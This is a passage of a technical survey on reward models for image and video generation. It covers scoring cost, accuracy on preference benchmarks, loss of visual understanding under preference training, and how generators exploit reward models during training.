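*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) selects images by the probability that InternVL3.5-8B, a general-purpose VLM, answers "yes". In *EmoFeedback²* (2025), a VLM judges the emotion an image conveys and revises the prompt. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for text that can answer with or without reasoning. The hardware varies, so small differences in the table mean little.

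| Model | Output | Hardware and batch size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | "Yes" probability | A100 | 0.04 s per image |
| DiT-Reward, from latents | Score from a head | RTX PRO 6000, batch of 1 | 0.054 s per image |
| HPSv3 | Score from a head | RTX PRO 6000, batch of 1 | 0.089 s per image |
| RationalRewards, 8B | Critique and scores | – | about 0.4 s per image |
| EmoFeedback² | Evaluation and revised prompt | H20, eight images | 9 s for all eight |
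| Fast-Slow Thinking RM, 8B (text) | One-token verdict | – | 0.12 s per pair |
| Fast-Slow Thinking RM, 8B (text) | Reasoning and verdict | A100, batch of 1 | 26 s per pair |

The RationalRewards figure is probably an average over a batch. On the GPU in the example above, an 8B model scoring one image at a time could write only about 50 tokens in 0.4 seconds, and a critique of several aspects needs far more.

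Generating images usually takes longer than scoring them when the scorer produces only one token. Bhatnagar measured 1.75 seconds to generate one 512 by 512 image with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using 40 denoising steps on an A100. At that rate, the 16,000 images take 7.8 GPU-hours to generate and 11 minutes to score. If a call with two images takes twice as long as a call with one, comparing every pair in both orders takes 5.3 hours, still less than generation.

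Judging takes a larger share of the total time when the generator is faster or the judge is slower. In their Flow-GRPO experiments, Yang and colleagues used 10 denoising steps for training images and 40 for evaluation. At 10 steps, Bhatnagar's generator would need about 0.44 seconds per image, roughly as long as one RationalRewards critique takes. In *EmoFeedback²*, generating eight images takes 11 seconds and writing the feedback takes 9, so feedback makes up 45% of each refinement round.

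A developer can also run the reward model only during training instead of at every request. In Bhatnagar's test, best-of-16 selection took 28.7 seconds per prompt, while the generator trained with Flow-GRPO took 1.75 seconds to make one image. At those rates, it takes about 134,000 prompts to save as much GPU time as 1,000 GPU-hours of training use. The training run took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so it breaks even at about 267,000 prompts. The trained generator also produced a correct image more often than best-of-16 did, by 5.5 and 6.5 percentage points in two human checks.

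Wang and colleagues similarly compare the 0.4 seconds per image that RationalRewards takes to critique an image and revise its prompt with the about 384 GPU-hours it takes to train one generator. The 0.4 seconds include only the time to run the VLM, and generating a new image from the revised prompt can take several times as long.

### Getting a score from fewer tokens

Distillation reduces inference compute the most. Z-Reward's student model generates one token instead of about 750, and it is more accurate than the 9B models that reason. The teacher must still generate reasoning for every training image, so distillation makes most sense when the reward model will score many more images than the training set contains.

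RewardDance's verdict-first format also needs only one token per score. An explanation that comes after the verdict can't affect it, so any benefit from explanations has to come from training on them.

Some reasoning models can skip the reasoning without further training. *RefReward-SR* (2026) describes a reward model for super-resolution, the task of adding detail to low-resolution images. In its fast mode, the input already contains an empty reasoning block, so the model outputs a score directly. Its performance was highly consistent with that in the full mode.

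Wu, Zhang and colleagues' model first gives a one-token verdict on two texts, then reasons only if it is uncertain, meaning that the two possible verdicts have similar probabilities and too much probability has gone to irrelevant tokens. Across three text benchmarks, the 8B model averaged 77.6 without reasoning, 84.2 with reasoning on every pair, and 84.3 with selective reasoning. Selective reasoning cut the average time by 27%, but the reduction ranged from 44% on RewardBench to under 10% on JudgeBench, where the pairs are harder. Images made by one generator for one prompt are often close in quality, so the reduction for them may be nearer the lower figure.

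### Reusing work between calls

If two calls begin with the same tokens, prefix caching lets the server keep the attention data for the shared part and process only the rest. If the instructions, the prompt and the reference image come first and the new image comes last, all 16 comparisons for a prompt can share the reference, which reduces the image tokens to process from 33 million to 17 million. RewardDance's input suits this arrangement because the reference is image 1. Judging each pair in both orders loses this reduction for half of the calls, because the new image comes before the reference.

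With Z-Reward, the image should come before the name of the quality dimension. The four calls for an image can then share its tokens, so the GPU processes the image only once.

A server can also cache the vision encoder's output for each image. In a full tournament of 16 images, each image appears in 15 pairs, so caching avoids 14 of every 15 encodings. The language model still has to process the image tokens for every pair. CLIP-style models benefit most from caching because they need only one vector per prompt and one per image, and the final inner product takes almost no time.

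### Memory for gradients

During ordinary scoring, the GPU can discard each layer's activations once the next layers have used them, so most of the memory holds the weights. HPSv3's 7 billion parameters take up about 14 GB at two bytes each, and its measured memory use peaked at 16 GB with one image. By the same calculation, Z-Reward's 27B teacher needs at least 54 GB and its 9B student at least 18 GB.

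Reward backpropagation has to store the reward model's activations or recompute them. The reward model's weights don't change, so the backward pass needs only the gradient with respect to the image and takes about as many operations as the forward pass. Computing a score and its gradient therefore takes about twice the compute of a score alone, or about three times if the activations are recomputed. The decoder and the denoising steps require additional memory.

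Backpropagating through the reward model can require fewer scores. Flow-GRPO compares a group of images for each prompt, while a ReFL-style method gets a usable gradient from one image. For 1,000 prompts and groups of 16, this could reduce the number of reward model calls from 16,000 to 1,000.

### Scoring while the generator runs

A reward model can score finished outputs while the generator is still making others. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) measures the benefit for a language model. A training step took 313 seconds with simple rule-based rewards and 563 seconds when a model judged the responses after generation had finished. Overlapping scoring with generation reduced this to 449 seconds, removing less than half of the extra time, and a faster judge brought it down to 337.

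A reward model can run on its own GPUs. According to *RollPacker* (2025), systems for training language models often reserve a fixed share of GPUs, such as 25%, for the reward model. A fixed share wastes capacity if it doesn't match the amount of scoring work.

*StageBreaker* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested separate GPUs for the reward model in video training, using six RTX PRO 5000 GPUs and 12 videos per training step. The reward models were UnifiedReward-Flex and VR-Thinker, which both reason in writing. With two GPUs reserved for the reward model and the other four handling generation and training, training ran at 71% to 78% of the speed it reached when all three tasks shared all six. The two reward GPUs were busy for only 36% of each step, so a third of the hardware did scoring work equal to about 12% of the available GPU time. Videos also reached the reward model a few at a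 time, and written reasoning is inefficient in such small batches.

In these tests, scoring and updating the generator together took 63% to 75% of a step when all the GPUs shared the work, so generation was not the main bottleneck. The generators build a video in chunks and typically need only four denoising steps per chunk. A video generator that takes 40 steps would spend about ten times as long on denoising, so generation could take most of the time.

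StageBreaker itself divides the work more finely. In policy-gradient training, the reward affects a video's gradient only through the advantage, so the GPUs can compute the rest first and multiply by the advantage once the scores arrive. This doesn't work for reward backpropagation, where the gradient starts from the score. Clipping, which limits the size of an update, depends on whether the advantage is positive or negative, so the system keeps a version of the precomputed result for each case. It also replays each video's denoising steps once instead of twice during the update, and moves VAE decoding and some training work to the reward GPUs when they would otherwise be idle. With the default settings, StageBreaker was 1.19 to 1.32 times as fast as sharing all six GPUs in the ordinary way.

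For video, moving data between processes can also take a large share of the time. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system that overlaps generation, decoding and scoring. With the video generator LTX-2.3, a training step took 322 seconds. Sending the data as raw bytes and unpacking it in separate worker processes reduced this to 252 seconds without changing the generator or the reward model.

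## How accurate are reward models, and what do the figures mean?

Preference accuracy is the share of human-labelled pairs in which a reward model favours the output that people preferred. Random guessing gets 50%, so a model at 65% is 30% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

A reward model usually can't get a perfect score because people disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer image A to image B, and the test label is the choice of one random person. The best a model can do on this pair is pick A, which matches the label 70% of the time. Two random people agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A good reward model can therefore match the labels more often than a second annotator does.

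Two ImageRewardDB annotators agreed on which image was better in 65.3% of pairs. If people split the same way on every pair, the split would be about 78 to 22, and a perfect model would match 78% of one annotator's labels. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would match only 65%. Any other mixture gives a maximum between these two figures. HPSv3 scores about 67% on this dataset, so it could be eleven points below the maximum or already close to it.

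### What to do with ties

Some models give both outputs in a pair the same score. An evaluator can count such a tie as an error, give it half credit, or leave the pair out. The choice changes both accuracy and rankings on IsoVRBench, the video benchmark from Li and colleagues. LiFT ties on 61% of pairs, and its accuracy is 19.5% if ties count as errors, about 50% with half credit, and 50.7% if tied pairs are left out. VisionReward ties on 21% of pairs and ranks seventh of nine models if ties count as errors, but second if tied pairs are left out.

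Giving tied pairs half credit matches the average result of breaking ties at random in best-of-n selection. Leaving tied pairs out can overstate a model's accuracy, because the model may tie mostly on the pairs that are hardest to judge.

Most ties occur because a model gives too few distinct scores. LiFT gave only ten on the benchmark, and 40% of clips got a 0.9. PickScore and VideoReward each gave about 15,000 and almost never tied. For Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing the digit the model writes with the average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, reduced ties from about half of the pairs to under 1%.

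### Eight results on four image test sets

To place DiNa-LRM among existing models, Liu, Yang and colleagues ran reward models of several designs on the same four test sets:

| Reward model | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.2% | 74.0% | 58.7% | 63.4% | 65.3% |
| PickScore | 62.7% | 79.4% | 65.7% | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| HPSv2 | 65.6% | 82.6% | 64.7% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
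| UnifiedReward | 63.8% | 83.1% | 72.0% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 58.5% | 82.7% | 66.1% | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| HPSv3 | 67.0% | 85.4% | 76.0% | 71.0% | 74.8% |
| DiNa-LRM, one noise level | 60.3% | 82.1% | 75.0% | 68.4% | 71.5% |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | 61.8% | 84.3% | 74.9% | 69.0% | 72.5% |

The averages favour models trained on data similar to the tests. ImageReward was trained on ImageRewardDB, HPSv2 on HPD v2, DiNa-LRM on HPDv3, and HPSv3 on all three datasets. GenAI-Bench is a fairer test because neither PickScore nor any of these models was trained on it. HPSv3 leads PickScore by 5.4 points on average but by only one point on GenAI-Bench, too small a gap to be reliable with roughly 1,700 pairs.

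DiNa-LRM shows the same effect. It scores within about a point of HPSv3 on HPDv3, but five to seven points behind it on ImageRewardDB, which DiNa-LRM was not trained on.

UnifiedReward-Think averages three points less than UnifiedReward, but this is weak evidence against written reasoning because newer versions of the two models reverse the order. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested versions that were both built on Qwen3.5-9B, and the reasoning model scored 3.6 points higher on GenAI-Bench and 7.6 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark.

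### Multimodal RewardBench 2

Older test sets contain old images and many contested labels. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) was designed to avoid both problems. It covers four tasks, and its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX.

Nine VLMs judged every candidate pair in both orders, and the team discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of these verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then judged each remaining pair. The team removed pairs with strong disagreement or no clear preference, which left about half of the annotated pairs. Annotators agree on 95.3% of the final image pairs, so high scores are possible, but the filtering removed many of the pairs that models find easy. Each model being tested also judges every pair in both orders, and both verdicts count, so a model that always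 picks the first image scores exactly 50%.

These are results that Kan and colleagues published in August 2026:

| Model | Kind | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, verified pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Scalar | 55.0% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| PickScore | Scalar | 57.6% | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| HPSv3 | Scalar | 60.2% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| UnifiedReward, 9B | Generative | 57.9% | 69.2% | 72.8% |
| UnifiedReward-Think, 9B | Generative | 65.5% | 72.8% | 81.7% |
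| UnifiedReward-Flex, 8B | Generative | 69.2% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| RubricRM, 9B | Generative | 72.0% | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General VLM | 66.3% | 63.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | General VLM | 72.7% | 66.2% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | General VLM | 67.5% | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General VLM | 70.8% | 65.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General VLM | 74.4% | 73.9% | 84.8% |

RubricRM is a pairwise model that writes a rubric for the prompt, gives each criterion a weight, and scores both images against it. It was the most accurate trained reward model in the comparison. Some of its lead may come from training on similar prompts. According to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), 390 of the 1,000 pairs use prompts from the EvalMuse dataset, and RubricRM's training data includes EvalMuse pairs. The benchmark draws only on test splits, so its prompts should be similar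 to the training prompts but not identical.

Label noise lowers a reward model's measured accuracy. Three experts rejudged the GenAI-Bench pairs, and Kan and colleagues kept only those for which all three agreed with the original label. The same HPSv3 model was ten points more accurate on these verified pairs, partly because wrong labels had been removed and partly because pairs that were close in quality had been removed too.

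Differences of a point or two in this table mean little. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and changing a VLM's instructions can shift its score by more than that. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.3% on GenAI-Bench for Kan and colleagues but 55.1% in the RationalRewards experiments. The MMRB2 figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro equals the one Hu and colleagues reported for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, and the two models' image-editing figures are also identical, so Kan and colleagues may have reused the older results.

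Most of the VLMs in the table compared two images directly, which is easier than scoring each image separately. *VIEScore2* (2026) presents an evaluator that ties its explanations to regions of the image, and tests it on MMRB2 by scoring each image alone. The evaluator reached 57.4%, compared with 56.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 61.4% for GPT-5.6-terra. Hu and colleagues measured 59.4% for the same Qwen model when it saw both images. A developer who needs pointwise scores should therefore not rely on accuracy measured by direct comparison.

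The ranking of scalar models and general VLMs depends on the benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, a general VLM with no preference training, beats the scalar model HPSv3 by six points on MMRB2 but loses to it by nearly eight on GenAI-Bench. MMRB2's prompts are more demanding, so accuracy there probably depends more on checking an image's content and less on judging how attractive it is.

### What preference training erases

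Su and colleagues measured that ability to check content by reversing the usual test, holding the image fixed and varying the prompt. For example, the model scores a photograph of a mug to the left of a plate twice, once with a correct caption and once with a caption that puts the mug on the right. The correct caption should get the higher score. Both scores are for the same image, so any credit the model gives for style alone cancels out.

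They converted five existing benchmarks of composition, spatial relations and counting into pairs of this kind. The table compares average accuracy on them with accuracy on ordinary preference pairs from ImageRewardDB:

| Model | Preferences | Visual understanding |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 68.2% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% |
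| UnifiedReward | 60.0% | 77.2% |
| VQAScore | 56.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-2B, no preference training | 55.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-2B, trained on preferences | 66.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-2B, trained on preferences and caption pairs | 66.3% | 85.3% |

HPSv3 scores 10.2 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on preference prediction but 12.9 points lower on visual understanding. HPSv3 was built on a different backbone, so the Qwen3-2B results are better evidence of what preference training does. Training that model on ImageRewardDB alone lowered its visual understanding scores by seven points on average, and by 18 points on WhatsUp.

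LoRA, training fewer layers and averaging weights all failed, as described with HPSv3's backbone, and stopping training early didn't help either. The early checkpoints had even less visual understanding, so ordinary overfitting can't explain its loss.

Su and colleagues also tried training without a new head. They used the probability of "yes" to the question of whether this is a good image of the prompt. This readout kept much more of the VLM's visual understanding throughout training, but its preference accuracy was two points lower than with a head. They conclude that it underfits the preferences. Their loss may be partly responsible:

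L = −log σ( P("yes" | x_w) − P("yes" | x_l) )

Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can't exceed 1. Even if the VLM is certain that one image is good and the other is bad, the predicted preference is only σ(1), or 73%, whereas a head has no such limit. Using the difference in log-odds instead would remove the cap and make the comparison of the two readouts fairer. In the RewardDance experiments, the "yes" readout trained generators slightly better than a head did.

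### Training on one image with two captions

The remedy that worked was to add the missing kind of data. Su and colleagues call it CrossPairs. Each training example contains one image x, a correct caption c₊ and a wrong caption c₋. The image-only part of the score is the same for both captions, so only m, the part that depends on the match with the prompt, affects the difference:

r(x, c₊) − r(x, c₋) = m(x, c₊) − m(x, c₋)

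The Bradley–Terry loss can fall only if the model gets better at matching images with captions.

The wrong captions come from simple edits to existing datasets. The edits swap attributes between objects, turn "left" into "right", or change a count by one. This produced 37,444 pairs without new images or human annotation. These pairs and the 119,765 preference pairs from ImageRewardDB together make up about a quarter of the training data.

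Adding them restored nearly all of Qwen3-2B's visual understanding and left its preference accuracy at 66.3%. Accuracy on one counting test rose to 71.7%, compared with 60.4% for the original VLM, but accuracy on one of the two spatial relations tests fell from 78.9% to 74.5%.

These tests resemble the training pairs, but the benefit also appeared on ordinary pairs of generated images. On the part of MJ-Bench where people judged which image matches the prompt better, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0%. It rose by seven points even for actions, which none of the caption edits target. The pairing itself also seems to matter, because when Su and colleagues used the same sources as ordinary question-answering data with a next-token loss, visual understanding reached 82.2%, compared with 85.3% for the pairs. With a different VLM, SmolVLM2, preference training again reduced visual understanding,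 and CrossPairs again recovered much of the loss.

SpatialScore is a narrower remedy because it specialises in spatial relations. A developer would have to combine it with another reward, since an image with a correct layout can still be unattractive.

### IsoVRBench: changing one thing in a video

Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to video. They start from a clip made by the generator Wan2.2, called the anchor, and damage it in one controlled way. The anchor is then the better clip by construction, so nobody has to label the pair. People checked only a sample of 45 pairs for each kind of damage, to confirm that the difference is visible. IsoVRBench has eight kinds, with 1,000 pairs of each. The table counts ties as errors:

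| Change to the anchor | Median reward model | Best reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold frames, so that motion stutters | 39.8% | 71.6% | 93% |
| Cut into six segments and shuffle them | 47.7% | 60.8% | 100% |
| Regenerate the motion between fixed frames | 56.8% | 84.7% | 100% |
| Change one attribute in the prompt and regenerate | 66.2% | 78.9% | 98% |
| Use 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | 76.8% | 80.5% | 84% |
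| Use a weaker generator from the same first frame | 69.2% | 76.3% | 98% |
| Use a weaker generator, 5B | 82.4% | 89.6% | 98% |
| Use a much weaker generator, 1.3B | 72.9% | 81.6% | 100% |

The first two changes reuse the anchor's own frames, so each frame looks as good as before and only the timing or order is wrong. The median model scores 39.8% on held frames and 47.7% on shuffled segments, which is below chance because of ties. Excluding ties, the medians are 54.2% and 53.1%. A typical video reward model can therefore barely detect these faults, but it does not favor videos that have them.

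Individual models vary widely:

| Reward model | Average, ties as errors | Average, ties left out | Held frames | Shuffled segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 73.3% | 73.6% | 71.6% | 60.8% |
| PickScore | 69.7% | 69.7% | 54.2% | 45.0% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex, 9B | 68.4% | 69.8% | 49.5% | 47.7% |
| UnifiedReward 2.0, 8B | 68.1% | 69.5% | 54.3% | 52.6% |
| VideoScore | 66.2% | 70.3% | 39.8% | 49.5% |
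| VideoScore, updated | 64.5% | 67.5% | 34.9% | 54.2% |
| VisionReward | 58.0% | 71.3% | 31.7% | 27.7% |
| VideoScore2 | 47.9% | 64.8% | 35.9% | 38.2% |
| LiFT | 19.5% | 50.7% | 8.9% | 11.9% |

General VLMs have the same weakness. GPT-4.1 averages 70.1% but gets only 58.9% on shuffled segments. Giving models more frames helped them detect stutter but rarely helped them detect shuffled segments. VideoReward was the exception, reaching 66.1% on shuffled segments with its best number of frames. That accuracy rose to 89.5% after further training on pairs with the same eight kinds of damage and new prompts.

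### Recognising the generator instead of judging the video

The five published benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined didn't reveal the weakness. Across the nine models, accuracy on shuffled segments has no significant rank correlation with scores on any of them. GenAI-Bench ranks the models in the same order as the test with the weaker 5B generator does.

Li and colleagues also predicted human preferences without using the videos. For each pair, their predictor picks the video whose generator wins more often against the other generator in the rest of the benchmark. It was right on 77.4% of pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench and 74.1% in GenAI-Bench, while VideoReward reached 73.2% and 69.9%. The predictor has the advantage of using votes from the benchmark itself, but a reward model can evidently reach a respectable accuracy by recognising which generator made each clip.

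The ability to tell generators apart is useless for training a generator on its own outputs, because all the candidates come from the same source. Hu and colleagues found a related gap on MMRB2, where judges' agreement with people was up to 12 points higher on pairs from different generators than on pairs from the same one.

### Does accuracy predict usefulness in training?

There is some evidence that a reward model's accuracy on preference data predicts how well it works for selecting outputs and training generators. Hu and colleagues report a strong correlation between judges' accuracy on MMRB2 and the results of best-of-n selection with those judges. In the RewardDance experiments, accuracy on unfamiliar preference data tracked the quality of the trained generator better than accuracy on data similar to the reward model's training set. It therefore makes sense for developers to test reward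 models on images and prompts from outside the models' training data.

In the CrossPairs experiments, two reward models with similar accuracy produced very different results when used for training. The two versions of Qwen3-2B, with and without caption pairs, have the same accuracy on ImageRewardDB and nearly the same on Pick-a-Pic, which neither saw in training (63.6% and 63.2%). Su and colleagues used each to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT and measured the generator's GenEval accuracy. With the caption-trained reward model, GenEval accuracy rose to 61.5% after 50 iterations. With the other, it fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. The two reward models differed only slightly in best-of-n selection, so selection results don't reliably predict training results either.

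IsoVRBench's training pairs provide another counterexample. Li and colleagues built two reward models with VideoReward's architecture and 160,000 pairs of intact and damaged clips. IsoVRM-Q2 learned from these pairs alone, while IsoVRM-VR started from VideoReward's weights. They then trained the same video generator with each reward. The last column shows how often people preferred its videos over those from the other two:

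| Reward model | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench | VBench-2.0 | MJ-Bench-Video | Generator's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 73.2% | 69.9% | 56.3% | 66.4% | 43.3% |
| IsoVRM-Q2 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 60.1% | 61.2% | 55.4% |
| IsoVRM-VR | 73.3% | 68.2% | 63.5% | 69.0% | 51.2% |

IsoVRM-Q2 is less accurate than VideoReward on three of the four benchmarks, yet people preferred the generator trained with it. The human comparison covered only 80 prompts, and repeated judgements of the same pair often differed, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better generator.

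Accuracy can also be measured on a different task from the one a reward model performs when training a generator. RationalRewards worked better than its larger teacher for training generators, although the two are almost tied on MMRB2. Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute this to steadier scores, because a general VLM can give very different grades to images of similar quality. MMRB2 tests which of two images a judge picks, whereas their training uses a separate grade for each image.

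Accuracy also does not depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose one model scores three images 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 1, 1.1 and 3. Both put every pair in the same order, so their accuracy is identical. Under Flow-GRPO's advantage formula, the middle image gets an advantage of 0 from the first model, so a generator trained with that model would learn nothing from the image. The second model gives it an advantage of −0.65, which would train a generator to avoid it.

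Narrower tests did show a difference between the two Qwen3-2B reward models before either was used to train a generator. The caption-trained version scored seven points higher on visual understanding and nearly six points higher on MJ-Bench's alignment pairs. GenEval measures much the same skills. An accuracy figure is more likely to predict a training result if the test pairs isolate the quality the developer wants to improve.

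## How do generators exploit a reward model, and does the design matter?

Training a generator to maximize a reward model's scores pushes it toward high-scoring images, including images that the reward model overrates. Best-of-n selection only chooses among images the generator already makes, but training changes the generator, so overrated images that were once one in a thousand can become most of its output.

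### What hacking looks like

How a generator exploits a reward depends on what the reward measures. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium with a policy-gradient method. With human-preference rewards, the images drifted towards recurring styles, colours and visual templates. With GenEval as the reward, backgrounds became very simple or disappeared, sometimes early in training. GenEval checks only the requested objects and their properties, so omitting the background doesn't lower the score.

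Loss of variety is harder to notice because each image can look good on its own. If a reward model slightly favours warm evening light, the generator can raise its average score by using that light for every prompt that allows it. Someone who looks at only one image per prompt may not notice the repetition.

### How to detect it

Developers can't detect reward hacking from the training score, since it rises whether or not the images improve. The easiest check is a second score withheld from training. If the training score keeps rising while the withheld score falls, the generator has probably started to exploit the reward. In *GARDO* (2025), for example, a generator trained without a penalty for drifting from the original model reached a high training score but did badly on a withheld aesthetic score, HPSv3 and diversity.

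A score withheld from training helps detect exploitation only if its weaknesses differ from the reward model's. A generator trained on HPSv2 can raise both its HPSv2 score and a withheld aesthetic score by making colours more vivid, and both scores can stay high even when a hand has an extra finger.

To measure variety, a developer generates many images for one prompt and calculates how similar they are. The Vendi score, for instance, estimates the effective number of different images in a set. The developer then compares the result with the original generator's. A varied set can still contain bad images.

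Blind human comparisons are the best test of quality, but they are too slow to run at every training step. They also need raters who check details and whether the output matches the prompt, because saturated colours can make a good first impression.

### Different rewards, the same blind spot

The most systematic comparison of hacking across reward types comes from Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates images as sequences of tokens, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

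- HPSv2, for human preference
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a fine-tuned VLM that judges whether the image matches the prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

Training with HPSv2 as the reward raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for matching the prompt, and the metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training with Grounding DINO or ORM raised the prompt-matching scores but lowered the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores. Of the eight scores tracked throughout training, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent rise under any of the rewards. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

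The generated images are consistent with these results. Training on HPSv2 produced oversaturated images, while training on either of the other two single rewards produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects. All four training runs also produced structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had artefacts and the other did not. A good reward model should score the clean image higher. The accuracy column gives half credit for ties:

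| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPSv2's accuracy is close to chance. UnifiedReward gives both images the same score on nearly half the pairs, but it is right 78% of the time on the rest. Finer scores might therefore help UnifiedReward but not HPSv2.

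The last row is ArtifactReward, the remedy Hong and colleagues propose. It uses an existing VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to check whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is the probability that the VLM answers "no". An automatic search rewrites the question to separate clean images from flawed ones, using only about 200 labelled examples. This tuning gives ArtifactReward an advantage over the other models on a test of images similar to those examples.

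Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward made the images look more realistic to GPT-4o, which rated them on the WISE benchmark. These are the results for the larger version of Janus-Pro, with 7 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Match to the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
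| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Training with HPSv2 alone made the images prettier but less realistic, a clear case of reward hacking. ArtifactReward reversed the loss of realism, but also some of the aesthetic gain. On the version with 1 billion parameters, however, HPSv2 training raised all three ratings, with realism rising from 0.36 to 0.45. A generator can thus pick up a reward model's flaws and still improve overall, especially if it was weak to begin with.

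### Are differentiable rewards easier to exploit?

One argument about how generators exploit reward models starts from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that people can't see but that completely change a network's output. Suppose that changing any one of an image's three million colour values by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the score by a millionth of a point. If every change follows the reward's gradient, the score rises by three points. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.002 points.

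Liu and colleagues warn that their own model, VideoReward, can continue to give high scores while people see a marked fall in video quality. They attribute this to the reward being differentiable.

Yet their clearest example of hacking doesn't use the reward's gradient. They trained a video generator with Flow-DPO, the flow-matching version of DPO, on pairs that VideoReward had ranked. A coefficient β controls how far the generator may move from the original. In one version β shrinks as the noise level t rises, following β(1 − t)², and in the other it is constant. The first three columns show how often VideoReward scored the trained generator's video higher than the original's:

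| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 83.2 |
| Flow-DPO, β shrinks with noise | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.9 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.4 |

With the shrinking coefficient, the generator won easily on visual and motion quality but lost most comparisons on text alignment, and its score on the separate VBench benchmark fell. The constant coefficient avoided both problems. Both runs used the same reward, so the difference came from the training method.

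Liang and colleagues also saw hacking without reward gradients, as did Hong and colleagues. *ReDiF* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to distil generators, explains why this is expected. Policy-gradient methods and methods that differentiate through the reward model estimate the same gradient of the average score if they use the same random sampler. Policy-gradient estimates are noisier, and these methods usually clip each update, but on average they push the generator towards the same errors.

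Controlled comparisons are scarce. *ReDiF* compares the two approaches with the same reward, starting weights and training budget, but its backpropagation version also uses a deterministic sampler and sends the gradient through only some of the steps, so those choices could explain any difference in the results. Backpropagation also usually raises the score faster, so its generator may have had more opportunity to exploit the reward after the same amount of training. A fairer test would use human ratings to compare the generators at equal training scores.

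The evidence so far supports only the claim that training on the reward model's gradients probably makes hacking faster. Using a reward model that writes its verdict in words removes those gradients, but the generator can still learn to produce whatever that model overrates.

### Do large generative rewards resist hacking?

Wu and colleagues claim that large versions of RewardDance resist exploitation by the generator. Their evidence is the variance of the reward, measured over windows of 1,000 training iterations. They interpret a narrow range of scores as a sign that the generator has collapsed into producing uniform, high-scoring images. Scores from reward models with 1 or 2 billion parameters settled into a narrow range as training continued, while those from the 26-billion-parameter model remained spread out. At 2 billion parameters, RewardDance's generative design also gave a wider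 spread than a model with a scalar head.

This evidence is indirect because the spread of scores depends on the reward model as well as the images. A small model might score three images 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, while a larger one scores the same images 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. In practice, further training doubled the spread of HPSv3's scores on the same Qwen-Image outputs. Comparing the spread of a head's scores with that of "yes" probabilities is harder still, because the two use different scales.

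The spread of scores also mixes variation between prompts with variation between images for one prompt. A generator could make nearly identical images every time someone asks for a dog and still get varied scores across prompts, because some prompts are harder than others. A reliably good generator would have a narrow range of high scores without any hacking.

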